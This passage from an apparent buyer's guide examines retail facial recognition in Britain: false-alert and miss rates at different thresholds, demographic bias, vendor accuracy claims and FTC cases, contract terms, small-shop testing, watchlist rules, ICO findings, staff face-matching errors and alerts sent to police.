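| 60 | 13% | 0.5 | 95% | 0.05 | 99% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 removes about nine in ten false alerts, but the system then misses about five more of every 100 visits by listed people. That seems worthwhile for a shop whose staff will confront people, though it lowers the vendor's hit rate. In *Key performance metrics*, the College of Policing warns users and vendors against focusing so much on the hit rate that the false alerts become unmanageable.

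At a high threshold, a shop would probably miss more genuine matches than the table suggests. The laboratory's pictures of the volunteers were full-face, evenly lit and taken on the same day as the walks, while a shop often enrols a still from a ceiling camera. Genuine matches with a poor picture score lower, so a high threshold rejects more of them. The hit rate also varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, even though the weather was bright on every day of filming.

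Buyers should ask how many watchlist pictures each camera will check faces against. Bunnings had a few hundred people on its list and Rite Aid had tens of thousands. With the same software and settings, the longer list could produce a hundred times as many false alerts. A shop that joins a shared watchlist also gets false alerts from other companies' entries.

### What public tests show, and for whom

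The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that vendors submit and publishes the results. Its one-to-many tests search for one face among many stored pictures, as a watchlist system does. According to CSIS's *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems*, the best algorithm's error rate fell from 4.1% in 2014 to 0.08% in April 2020.

Those error rates are for good photographs. *Facial Recognition Technology* (National Academies, 2024) links the remarkable gains specifically to posed photographs taken in controlled conditions, such as those for passports and driving licences. Corsight's software missed about 11% of walks past a street camera at the threshold of 55, more than 100 times NIST's best figure of 0.08%. The two tests used different algorithms and settings, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but the miss rate at a shop door will be well above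 0.08%. The NIST results are more useful for ruling vendors out, because an algorithm that does badly with passport-style photographs is unlikely to do better with a shoplifter in a hood.

Satisfied customers can mislead in the same way. Some stadiums use face matching to let in fans who have signed up for ticketless entry, while Madison Square Garden uses it for surveillance (Asari, 2026, *Powerful AI is making facial recognition better at identifying you*). A vendor's success with ticketless entry is poor evidence of how well its system will work with a watchlist, because fans who want to get in look at the camera and people on a watchlist may not.

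NIST has also found that many algorithms produce significantly more false matches for some groups. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, a complaint against a vendor discussed below, false match rates were higher for West and East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and higher for women than for men. Security Magazine's *Top five misconceptions about face recognition* reports that in one NIST study, many of the algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. It also mentions several algorithms with fairly even results. A buyer therefore needs results for the exact product and version on offer, not an industry average.

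The British test shows how much the gap depends on the threshold. At 50, against the full list of 180,000, the false alert rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white men and women. Scaled to a list of 18,000, that is about one false alert for every 375 Black women, compared with one in 1,900 for all volunteers. The laboratory judged this setting not equitable because the rate for the worst-affected group exceeded the College's suggested limit of one in 1,000. Differences by age were also large at low thresholds. At 45, the rate was 3.23% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.30% for those aged 12 to 20.

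At a setting of 55, the laboratory judged the software equitable because the differences were no longer statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, which the laboratory says is too few to reveal a difference between groups. Its averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks, and that one Asian man and one Black man set off the other two. No white volunteer set off any. A buyer who reads "no significant difference" in a vendor's report should check how many errors that finding is based on.

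An average rate can also hide how often the system flags one person, as the woman with five alerts shows. A rate of 0.17% would not reassure her if she shopped there every week.

The laboratory balanced its list, with about 30,000 pictures for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. Few shops' lists will be balanced like that, and the make-up of the list affects who is wrongly flagged. If most of the people on the list are young Black men, most of the people wrongly flagged will probably be other young Black men, even if the software treats every group alike on a balanced list.

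Journalists sometimes present the results of one of these tests as if they applied to the whole technology. Novara Media's *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* reported false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figures most likely come from National Physical Laboratory (2025) research on Cognitec software, which police use to search stored pictures. They are alarming, but they describe one product at one setting. Facewatch (2023) made the opposite mistake when it told customers that racial bias in modern algorithms was "pretty much eliminated". Such a claim means little without a threshold, because Corsight's algorithm had no false alerts at thresholds above 61 but a large gap between groups at 45.

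### What Facewatch's 99.98% counts

Facewatch's published accuracy figures describe different parts of its system. In August 2023 it gave 99.87% for its algorithm in "live conditions". In a notice about its human analysts, it gave 99.97% for humans and AI together. One article in Facewatch's *I never expected to be attacked. It was incredibly upsetting* gives 99.98% for the "primary algorithm", before a second algorithm checks its results. In 2026 Biometric Update gave the same 99.98% for two algorithms plus human review. If one algorithm reaches 99.98% alone, adding a second algorithm and a trained person should improve the figure, or at least change it.

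Like Sainsbury's, the company does not say what the figure is a percentage of, and there are at least three possibilities. It also does not say how long the watchlist was or who did the measuring.

The figure could be the share of alerts that are right. Facewatch sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*, so on this reading only about 100 were wrong nationwide that year. Most customers would take the figure this way, particularly when the trade press prints it near a count of alerts, as Biometric Update's *Sainsbury's triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores* did.

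It could be the share of unlisted visitors who set off no alert. If 2,000 shops each had 1,000 visitors a day, that would mean 400 false alerts a day, nearly a quarter of the alerts Facewatch sent daily in the first half of 2026.

Or it could be the share of all visitors whom the system handles correctly, including the thousands it rightly ignores. Read this way, the figure is least impressive. In the blog post *Facial recognition* (May 2026), Dix estimated that about one shop visit in 10,000 involves shoplifting. A system that never sent an alert would then be 99.99% accurate, which is better than Facewatch's figure. Dix is right that when the people a system is looking for are rare, high overall accuracy is easy to achieve and a shop can learn almost nothing from it. But he miscalculates when he says that a system equally accurate with thieves and everyone else would produce one wrong alert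 for each right one, since his own inputs give two. He also guesses, plausibly, that Facewatch took its figure from a test with roughly equal numbers of shoplifters and other people.

Facewatch has not published enough to show which of these the 99.98% figure means. Under any of them, the figure leaves out listing errors and approach errors. Facewatch's chief executive said that cases the Guardian had reported "relate to human error", by which he may have meant errors by shop staff. But if the 99.98% includes human review, it should at least reflect errors by Facewatch's own analysts.

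Facewatch could settle the matter, because it has better data than any laboratory. Its analysts can review every alert for seven days, and shop staff can mark an alert "no match". The company could publish the share of alerts that its analysts rejected and the share that shops rejected afterwards. A prospective customer should ask for both, along with the share that staff ignored. An ignored alert disappears from the shop's screen within an hour, so a low number of "no match" reports might only mean that staff were busy.

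### What two vendors claimed and what they could prove

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software used in home security systems and smart home panels. From late 2018 to early 2024, it advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces, and it told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. It also said that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video.

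According to the FTC's complaint, IntelliVision had no testing to support its claims about accuracy and bias, and not enough to support its claim about photos. It had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those pictures. IntelliVision had also submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The results, which customers could have checked on NIST's website, showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and that the algorithms were not among the best 100 at recognising that two pictures show the same person. A vendor's statement that NIST tested its algorithm doesn't show that the algorithm is good, so a buyer has to look up the score.

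IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid nothing. The order became final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). It bars the company from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to fake faces unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. Other buyers can ask vendors for the records that the FTC requires for each test, which any vendor with a real test can supply: the date, method and results, how many pictures and how many different people it used, where the pictures came from, any alterations to them, any information collected on demographics and skin tone, and anything that calls the results into question.

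Evolv sells walk-through scanners that look for weapons, mostly to schools, stadiums and hospitals. Its case shows how a vendor can present a test as independent, though it doesn't involve face recognition. Evolv claimed that its AI would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items like laptops, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student. After the school raised the sensitivity, about half of the alarms were false. EFF, an American digital rights group, quoted the FTC's allegation that calling the product a weapons detector rather than a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction".

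Evolv cited a report by a university sports security centre as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, had negative findings removed from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. The public report was 25 pages long. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 52-page version, released only by mistake, in which the scanners detected 58% of knives.

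Evolv disputed the allegations and said that the FTC had objected only to past marketing, not to how well the product worked. The settlement required Evolv to have evidence for future claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, many of which ran for several years. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) limits this right to schools that signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excludes any that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had been able to judge the product for themselves. Schools that cancelled stopped paying but got no refund. Stadiums and hospitals got no right to cancel. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, thought the right to cancel was at the very edge of the agency's powers, and another commissioner voted against that part of the settlement.

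Both cases concern false advertising, and the agency voted 5–0 to bring each, so its retreat from discrimination claims should not stop it from bringing similar cases. But a regulator can take years to act, and a shop that bought a system because of a false claim will mostly have to rely on its contract.

### What to ask for and put in the contract

| Ask for | A useful answer | An answer to distrust |
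|---|---|---|
| False alert rate | False alerts per visit by unlisted people, with the threshold and watchlist size | "99.98% accurate" |
| Miss rate | A result from cameras and enrolment pictures like the shop's | A result from passport-style photographs |
| Results by sex, age and skin tone | Rates for each group, with the number of people and errors | "No bias" |
| An independent test | The full report, including who paid for it and designed it | A summary on the vendor's website |
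| Logs | Every alert with both pictures, the score, the threshold and what staff did | A monthly count of alerts |
| The product tested | The same version the shop will get | An earlier product or a partner's algorithm |

Vendors' standard contracts may promise little. Rite Aid accepted one in which the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy. A buyer should ask for a warranty that the system will stay below a stated false alert rate and miss rate in the buyer's shop, at a stated threshold and watchlist size. A bare promise of "99% accuracy" is not enough. The contract should let the buyer leave and recover its money if a test shows that the system exceeds either rate.

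The contract should specify how soon the vendor deletes the faces of unlisted visitors, whether it may train software on them, who else can receive the watchlist, and what happens to all this data when the contract ends. It should also set security standards. The FTC criticised Rite Aid for service contracts that had no such standards or only minimal ones. A shop has less control over these matters when the vendor is the data controller, as Facewatch says it is, so written terms matter more.

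The shop also needs the right to test the system with volunteers, show the results to a regulator, and export the alert log, including alerts that the vendor's analysts rejected. The vendor should give notice before it changes the algorithm or the threshold, since either change can invalidate earlier tests.

A small shop has little power to change a vendor's contract, but it can still question the vendor before signing, and a trade association could do this for all its members. A vendor that won't put its false alert rate in writing, even for a customer about to sign, has probably either not measured the rate or got a poor result.

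### A test a small shop can run

UK police forces measure their hit rate by adding officers or staff to a test list and having them walk past the camera, which the College of Policing calls seeding. A shop can do the same with perhaps 50 employees, relatives and friends, including people of different ages and skin tones. Each volunteer should agree in writing, as Illinois law requires, and the shop should delete their data afterwards.

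The test conditions should be as difficult as those in normal use. The shop should use its own cameras and enrol the volunteers from its own video stills. The volunteers should visit on a winter evening as well as a sunny morning, some of them in hats, and nobody should look up at the camera on purpose. As the laboratory did, the vendor can run the same video twice, with the volunteers on the list and then without them, so that every walk counts towards both the miss rate and the false alert rate. It can also record scores well below the normal threshold, so that the shop can see what the results would have been at any higher setting.

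A test with 50 volunteers gives a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the system misses 5 of them, the estimate is 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. A test of this size is enough to identify a system that misses half the volunteers.

Showing that false alerts are rare is much harder. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a shop that sees no false alerts in *n* trials can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If the 50 volunteers make 10 walks each without a false alert, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 18 false alerts a day in a shop with 3,000 visitors. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a false alert, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000. One false alert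 in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

Repeated walks by one person are not independent, so they provide even less evidence than their number suggests. A volunteer who resembles nobody on the list will set off no alert on any of ten walks. The test should therefore be judged by the number of people, and 50 volunteers with no false alerts show only that fewer than about 6% of people would set one off. Professional testers face the same limit. At a threshold of 63, the laboratory saw no false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks and reported a rate below one in 20,000 for a list of 18,000. By the rule above, those walks could support only about one in 13,000, even if they were all independent.

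A small shop can avoid some of this by testing against a much longer list than it will use. Ten times as many pictures should produce about ten times as many false alerts, so the shop can divide the measured rate by ten to estimate the rate for its real list. The vendor would have to supply pictures of people who look broadly like those on the real list, and the law must allow it to use them for this purpose.

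The shop can also get trials from its own customers. Once it has a lawful reason to scan them and has put up its signs, it can run the system for ten days while forbidding staff to approach anyone because of an alert. At 3,000 visitors a day, this gives 30,000 visits. Someone who does not work in the store should compare both pictures for every alert, because a false alert that staff accept as correct will not be counted as an error. In Illinois, this stage is practically impossible without a release from each visitor. Elsewhere, it scans thousands of people without exposing any of them to a false accusation.

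Staff need testing too, because the College counts the human decision, along with the software, as part of a system's accuracy. During an ordinary shift, a manager can send employees test alerts that pair a volunteer with somebody else's picture, and record how often they reject them. The pairs should be the wrong matches that scored highest in the video test, since real false alerts usually involve people who look alike. Employees should know that tests happen but not which alerts are tests. Only volunteers should appear in the pictures of visitors, so that no customer gets stopped.

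The shop should repeat all this every year, the interval the FTC set for Rite Aid, and after it moves a camera, changes the threshold, installs new software or greatly lengthens the watchlist. A test with fifty volunteers is too small to reveal a modest difference between groups, since the laboratory could not establish one at its usual threshold with 401. To guard against such a difference, the shop has to rely on larger published tests and on a threshold high enough to make false alerts rare for everyone. Before testing starts, the manager should write down which results would lead the shop to raise the threshold and which would lead it to cancel the contract.

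## Putting people on a watchlist and acting on alerts

A test with volunteers measures how well the software recognises faces, but not whether the people on the watchlist belong there or what staff will do after an alert. In Britain these questions matter beyond a single shop, because Facewatch runs one database for competing retailers, so one manager's report can set off alerts in shops the person has never visited.

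Facewatch publishes a privacy notice and advice for its customers. Much of the other public information about its watchlist comes from a legal complaint that Big Brother Watch made to the ICO in July 2022. The complaint concerned Facewatch and the Southern Co-operative, a supermarket chain that used Facewatch's system in 35 shops. AWO, a law firm specialising in data rights, drafted the complaint, partly from Facewatch documents that may since have changed.

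### Who can enrol a person, and on what evidence

Each business that subscribes to Facewatch chooses which employees and guards may report incidents. A report must include a witness statement showing that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a particular person, and Facewatch checks for both. According to SmarterArticles' summary of the complaint, a watchlist entry holds the date of the offence, a photograph, a short description of the incident and the person's name, if known.

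A Facewatch entry requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, and nobody has to tell the police about it. A British police officer needs roughly the same grounds to arrest someone, but after an arrest other people examine the evidence and the suspect can give his side. A Facewatch entry takes effect without either step, and the person usually does not know about it until a guard approaches him.

Facewatch's check should stop reports that describe no crime, but it is much less likely to stop a clear, sincere report about the wrong person. The manager who misread the time on a recording, and so enrolled a man who had paid for his razor blades, would sign a clear statement because he believed it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to compare the recording with the till records. Still, requiring a signed statement makes one person answerable and makes that person write down what they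 saw. This could have slowed enrolment at Rite Aid, which told staff to push for as many enrolments as possible.

Facewatch and the complainants disagree about what shops could report. According to the complaint, the system's categories included verbal abuse, "urban explorer" and "other", none of which has to involve a crime, and shops could report incidents up to two years old. In its reply, Facewatch said it does not accept reports of "unwanted conduct" and requires documented evidence of a crime. Both may be right, since reviewers could reject reports in categories the system offers. Facewatch could show how strict its reviewers are by publishing the share of reports they reject.

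In 2023 Facewatch told the ICO that it was concentrating on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences. Its April 2025 notice includes neither condition, and defines a "subject of interest" as someone reasonably suspected of an unlawful act. That month, a B&M shop in Cardiff barred a man after wrongly accusing him of a single theft of £75 of goods. Either a £75 theft counts as significant, or the limit is looser than Facewatch's 2023 statement implied.

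Facewatch also chooses not to list people who appear to be under 18, or 80 and over, unless they have threatened someone's safety. It relies on software that estimates age from a face, which could easily mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. It has promised to keep vulnerable people off the list, but this depends on the employee who fills in a theft report recognising, for example, that someone who took goods without paying has dementia.

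### How an entry reaches other shops, and when it ends

Shops that use Facewatch cannot send watchlist entries to each other. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, told Biometric Update that the company "stores and shares all the data, not the stores". It draws a separate watchlist for each location from its national database, based on where it expects each person to offend. In 2022 a report from a London shop could reach subscribers within 8 miles, an area of about 200 square miles, or a third of Greater London. A report from a very rural shop could reach those within 46 miles, an area of about 6,600 square miles, or four fifths the size of Wales.

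Limiting alerts to a certain radius makes sense for thieves who steal near home, and it means a shoplifter in Leeds won't trigger alerts in Plymouth. But if someone who lives in the countryside is listed by mistake, the area might include every large supermarket he can reach.

Only the shop that wrote an incident report can view it. This keeps details of the allegation from spreading, and data protection law generally favours sharing as little as possible. But a guard in another shop that gets the alert sees only a label such as "theft" and cannot judge whether the evidence behind it was sound.

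An entry normally lasts 12 months from the last recorded incident, so a new report restarts the 12 months. Facewatch removes an incident if a court acquits the person, if the authorities find there was no crime, or if they drop the case. A person listed by a shop that never called the police has no such decision to rely on and has to persuade Facewatch directly.

Police keep their watchlists for much less time than shops do. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* tells forces to load the list no more than 24 hours before an operation and to use an up-to-date, suitable picture of each person. Officers destroy the list afterwards. A shop can't copy this exactly, because its cameras run every day, but it could recheck its entries every few months and remove those with weak evidence or a poor photograph.

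### Who answers for the data

In its privacy notice, Facewatch calls itself the controller of all the data, but its advice to customers says that a shop is a data controller when "inputting and using your data" and that Facewatch is the controller for the services in its system. The second description better fits what happens. Under it, the shop would be responsible for the accuracy of its reports and what its guards do, and Facewatch for the list, the matching and the decision to share.

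A shop that relied on Facewatch's assurance that it need not worry about compliance might not realise that it was still responsible for the two duties most likely to hurt someone if handled badly.

The ICO has considered whether retailers share responsibility for Facewatch's processing, but it has not published its view. In July 2023 it received a freedom of information request for that view. The ICO (2023) replied in August that it held relevant information but would not release it, citing confidential legal advice and the risk to its investigations. Thousands of shops therefore use the system without knowing how the ICO thinks responsibility is divided.

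### What the regulator found, and when

The ICO reached its findings on Facewatch before Big Brother Watch complained, although Big Brother Watch described them as vindicating its complaint. The ICO sent Facewatch a compliance assessment on 9 February 2022, and Facewatch responded with more information on 10 March. Big Brother Watch complained in July, which may have prompted the ICO's request for further information on 22 September. Facewatch supplied more on 21 November, and the ICO closed the case on 28 March 2023.

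In its reply to the complaint, Facewatch said it "operates in full adherence with the law", although the regulator had told it otherwise in February. Facewatch may have thought its March response had dealt with the matter, but the case was still open.

In the closure letter, the ICO (2023) listed these breaches:

| Provision | What it asks of a business |
|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 5(1)(a) | Use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly |
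| Article 5(1)(b) | Collect data for a stated purpose and do not reuse it for an incompatible one |
| Article 5(1)(e) | Keep data no longer than the purpose needs |
| Article 6 | Have a general lawful basis |
| Article 9 | Have a special justification for using biometric data |
| Article 10 | Use data about crimes only as the law specifically allows |
| Recital 38 | Give children particular protection |
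| Data Protection Act 2018, Schedule 1, paragraph 10 | Show that the use is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, and serves a substantial public interest |

The recital explains the law and is not itself a rule, so the usual count of "eight breaches" is slightly too high. The list does not include accuracy, which Article 5 also requires. The ICO's conclusions therefore concerned whether Facewatch had proper legal grounds, was open enough and kept data too long. The ICO did not find that shops had listed the wrong people or that the software had matched the wrong faces.

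The ICO accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate interest of Facewatch and its customers, and that the law allowed them to use biometric data for that purpose. But it objected that Facewatch had not given enough weight to the rights of the people it scanned and listed. After Facewatch made changes, the ICO decided it did not need to take regulatory action.

The ICO blacked out all of those changes in the letter it released, but its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, named three in a blog post three days after the decision. Facewatch had narrowed its list to repeat or significant offenders, appointed a data protection officer and begun to protect vulnerable people from enrolment (Bonner, 2023). The ICO also advised Facewatch to audit its procedures, keep its privacy policy, impact assessment and other risk documents under review, and write down what the data protection officer does.

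Most of that advice produces documents, but narrowing the watchlist reduces the number of people whom guards could stop because of a listing error. The reduction is small if Facewatch applies the limit loosely, and the ICO set no public measure that would show whether it does.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) called it "deeply disappointing" that so many breaches had led only to advice, and noted that Spain had fined a supermarket chain under essentially the same law. The ICO could answer that it changed the practice of a vendor serving many retailers without years of litigation, whereas the Spanish fine applied to one chain. The ICO also told Facewatch that it would return to the matter, and might take enforcement action, if it learned of further incidents.

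The ICO's silence about necessity is harder to defend. The 2023 request also asked for its assessment of whether scanning everyone was necessary when ordinary cameras and guards were available, and the ICO withheld that too. An Australian tribunal later explained its reasons on the same question at length. British shops have only the ICO's conclusion, and Bonner warned that the decision covered Facewatch "at a point in time" and was not a blanket approval.

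The ICO added Bonner's warning to its blog on 22 May 2023, after Facewatch had announced that the "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch" and printed the slogan on trade fair banners above the ICO's logo. The same day, the ICO publicly asked Facewatch to revise the statement and remove the logo. Facewatch deleted the post, but its customer page still quotes the ICO's favourable sentence without mentioning the breaches.

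### The 2026 guidance and the planned law on police use

In July 2026 the ICO published advice for small shops that starts from the complaint that data protection law favours thieves. The blog post launching it, *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026), tells shopkeepers they may use and share footage, but says there is "a high bar" for face recognition in public places.

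The ICO's *Using personal information to protect your business from crime* says a shop that wants to use facial recognition must show that it is necessary and that alternatives would not be enough. The shop must write a detailed impact assessment and a short document explaining how it handles data about crimes, and put up clear signs. It must also consider "on a case-by-case basis" whether someone belongs on a watchlist, so it cannot add everyone staff have ever suspected. The ICO does not say how strong the evidence against each person must be.

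The ICO's example of an ordinary staff notice comes closer to a standard. A customer attacks a cashier, and the shopkeeper, Ruth, records the date, what happened and the risk he poses. She posts one picture behind the counter, where customers can't see it, and sets a date, perhaps three months ahead, to update or remove it. The ICO tells shops to limit such notices to the known facts and to use clear pictures. That would allow "left without paying on 3 March" but not "thief", which is a conclusion. A face-matching entry can reach far more people than Ruth's notice, so it deserves at least the same care.

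The ICO suggests a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interest", which Parliament created in 2025, for sharing information about suspects among staff. A business that uses it does not have to weigh its own interest against the person's rights, which is the test Facewatch failed. The ICO doesn't say whether face matching can rely on this basis, and a shop would still need the separate justification for biometric data. If face matching can rely on it, the balance between the business's interest and the person's rights, which troubled the ICO in 2022, would carry less weight.

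The government's planned law on face recognition will not fill the gap. In November the government responded to a consultation on police use. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a plan that would cover law enforcement "and other public bodies" and create a new independent overseer. For private businesses, the government promises only measures to ensure "consistency" with the police. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, had already expressed concern in July that the plan left out private companies, Biometric Update reported. Under the current plan, the overseer could examine how police respond to a shop's alert but would have no clear power over the shop's watchlist.

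### What staff have to decide

UK data protection law sets stricter conditions for decisions made without human involvement. Facewatch tells shoppers that their rights over automated decisions don't apply because people are meaningfully involved. The ICO says that human input must be active and have a real influence on the outcome. Facewatch's argument therefore depends on how the employee responds to an alert. If she sends away everyone whose picture appears on her phone, the decision is effectively automated.

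A shop worker who receives an alert has to judge whether the watchlist picture and the new picture show the same person, whether the customer in front of her is the person in the new picture, and whether the watchlist entry justifies doing anything. She can't properly check the entry, because she can't see the report behind it. The privacy lawyer Lauren Wills-Dixon argued in Gordons' *Lauren Wills-Dixon discusses facial recognition’s risks for retailers in The Grocer* (2026) that an alert can never be conclusive evidence. What happens after an alert determines whether the system protects staff or gets the retailer into trouble.

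People are bad at comparing strangers' faces. Kemp, Towell and Pike (1997), in *When Seeing Should Not Be Believing*, had volunteers shop at a supermarket using credit cards with photographs on them. The cashiers accepted more than half of the cards that showed someone other than the shopper.

Experience in matching faces seems to help less than one would hope. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp, Jenkins and colleagues asked passport officers to compare live people with photographs. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in another test they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but neither length of service nor training explained why.

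Checking a shop alert may be harder than either, because the software picks out the visitors who most resemble someone on the list. White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues (2015) studied that situation in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants had to find a person among likely matches an algorithm had picked from a large passport database, and they made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did about as well as students. Specialist examiners with long training beat both groups by 20 percentage points, but a shop is unlikely to have one on staff.

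People are more likely to reach a conclusion if a computer has suggested it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or as different people. In all three experiments, accuracy fell when the label was wrong.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how an earlier judgment affects people comparing faces. More than 300 volunteers rated how similar pairs of faces were, and some saw pairs labelled with a judgment supposedly made by a computer or another person. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers could tell matching pairs from different ones just as well with labels as without, but a "same" label made them more likely to call any pair a match. Labels credited to a human had as much influence as those credited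 to a computer, even though the volunteers trusted people less.

Nobody in these experiments risked an argument with an angry customer. A guard who faces that risk might look more carefully, or might want to get it over with. It isn't obvious how large either effect would be, so the experiments' error rates are only a rough guide to those in a shop.

Still, how well staff check alerts affects how many innocent people they approach. The shop with 3,000 visitors a day gets about three wrong alerts and 0.9 right ones daily. If its staff wrongly accept 14% of the false matches, as the passport officers did, they will approach about three innocent people a week. If they accept half, as the cashiers did, they will approach 10 or 11, more than the six or so listed people who trigger a correct alert. A better threshold would reduce all these numbers, so a shop can't use its human check as a substitute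 for setting the software properly.

### Rules for acting on an alert

A second check can catch some of the false matches that the first person accepts. If two people each accept 14% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about 2%. In practice the mistakes are related, since a pair of faces that fools one person often fools another. To avoid making them more so, the shop should have the second person judge the pictures without knowing what the first decided, because Howard and colleagues found that a human verdict sways people too. Facewatch's process does not meet this condition, since the shop's guard knows that any alert on his phone has already passed an analyst's check.

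The percentage in Facewatch's alerts probably makes this worse. Facewatch sends only alerts that reach 99% similarity or that an analyst has approved, so the percentage rarely gives a guard a reason to doubt a match. A score can be useful if it separates strong matches from weak ones, and Rite Aid's staff would have been better off with one. A shop could ask Facewatch to leave out the percentage and mark uncertain matches instead.

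The person who approaches a customer should be someone who has done well at comparing faces, not whoever is working at the door. The passport study found large differences between individuals, so a shop can learn more from a short face-comparison test than from a job title. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) describes the Sainsbury's employees who receive alerts as trained, but the value of that training depends on what they learned. Staff can be taught to use the system in an hour, but comparing faces takes longer to teach, and *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp, Burton and colleagues, 2019) found that short courses produced no improvement.

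To avoid approaching the wrong person, the employee who compared the pictures should also make the approach, carrying the new picture and checking clothing as well as the face. A colleague who hears "man in a grey anorak" over the radio is likely to stop the first one he sees. Even a direct comparison can fail, as in the south London Sainsbury's case, where an employee looked back and forth between her phone and the customer several times before nodding to her colleagues but still identified the wrong man.

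The most useful rule is that nobody is asked to leave because of an alert alone. A shop in England may ask almost anyone to leave without giving a reason, provided it does not discriminate unlawfully, so the shop has to adopt this rule itself. The Southern Co-operative asked people it had banned to leave, and had staff approach others on the list and ask "how can I help?" That question does an innocent customer no harm and lets a thief know he has been noticed. Asking a person to leave should require something more, such as a name that matches a ban, an employee who remembers the original incident, or a fresh attempt to steal.

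The rule can put staff at risk. Bunnings persuaded the Australian tribunal that removing known violent people at the door led to fewer assaults than confronting them later, and an offer of help is a poor response to someone who threatened a cashier with a knife. If a watchlist entry carries a warning for violence, staff could keep their distance and call a manager, who would make the second check before anyone spoke to the visitor. That would delay the response by a minute or two, which seems reasonable when a mistaken match would mean treating an ordinary shopper as dangerous.

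Each alert needs a record of who compared the pictures, what they decided and what staff then did. Under the ICO's checklist, organisations should identify false matches, record error rates where appropriate and correct rates that are too high. Facewatch keeps alerts for only seven days, and its notice lists a 48-hour retention period for some alert records. The vendor may have nothing left to examine if a customer complains a fortnight later, so the shop has to keep its own record.

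### Passing alerts and evidence to the police

In July, Salivio (2026) reported in *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts* that the instant police alerts Facewatch planned for high-risk offenders are part of a larger platform, Facewatch Live. Testing began on 23 October. The free platform assembles incident reports, recordings and witness statements into case files for police forces. It can also pass data to Opal, the national police intelligence unit for organised theft. Facewatch would not say which forces are taking part.

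Campaigners sharply criticised the new platform, warning of wrongful intrusion (Woodhams, 2026, *‘Cowboy policing’*). Big Brother Watch's *TechRadar* (2026) quotes the group's director calling Facewatch's business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system". The "pre-crime" objection fits the alerts better than the case files, because a file concerns something that has allegedly happened, and shops have always reported crimes to the police. A file might even help someone listed by mistake, because an officer who watches the recording could find that there was no crime, and Facewatch would then have to remove the incident.

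A copy of a mistaken file may remain in police systems after Facewatch deletes its own. The ICO lets shops send evidence to the police without first writing an impact assessment, as long as they share only what the police need for the investigation and record what they sent. A retailer that uses an automatic platform should make sure it can still produce that record and tell the police when it withdraws an allegation.

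An instant alert sends police to someone who, on that visit, has done nothing except enter a shop. Charlie Whelton of the civil liberties group Liberty told The Next Web's *UK shops are about to get a four-second line to the police* that, in effect, it "is not against the law" to walk into a shop, whatever one has done before. Facewatch said alerts take four seconds on average to arrive, which leaves little time to compare two faces carefully and almost none for a shop employee to press "no match". Officers still need their own grounds for an arrest, but they will arrive expecting a high-risk offender. A deployer could agree to use the function only if a named employee confirms each match before the alert is sent.

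Devon and Cornwall Police's policy on live face recognition does not cover commercial systems run by others, or sharing data to help run one. Under the policy, such arrangements would need additional agreements and audits. The force has also adopted direct crime reporting through Auror after a trial, according to South West Londoner. This is consistent with the policy, because a crime report is not a live match. A shop that wants officers to receive its alerts should ask the force for the written agreement that covers them.

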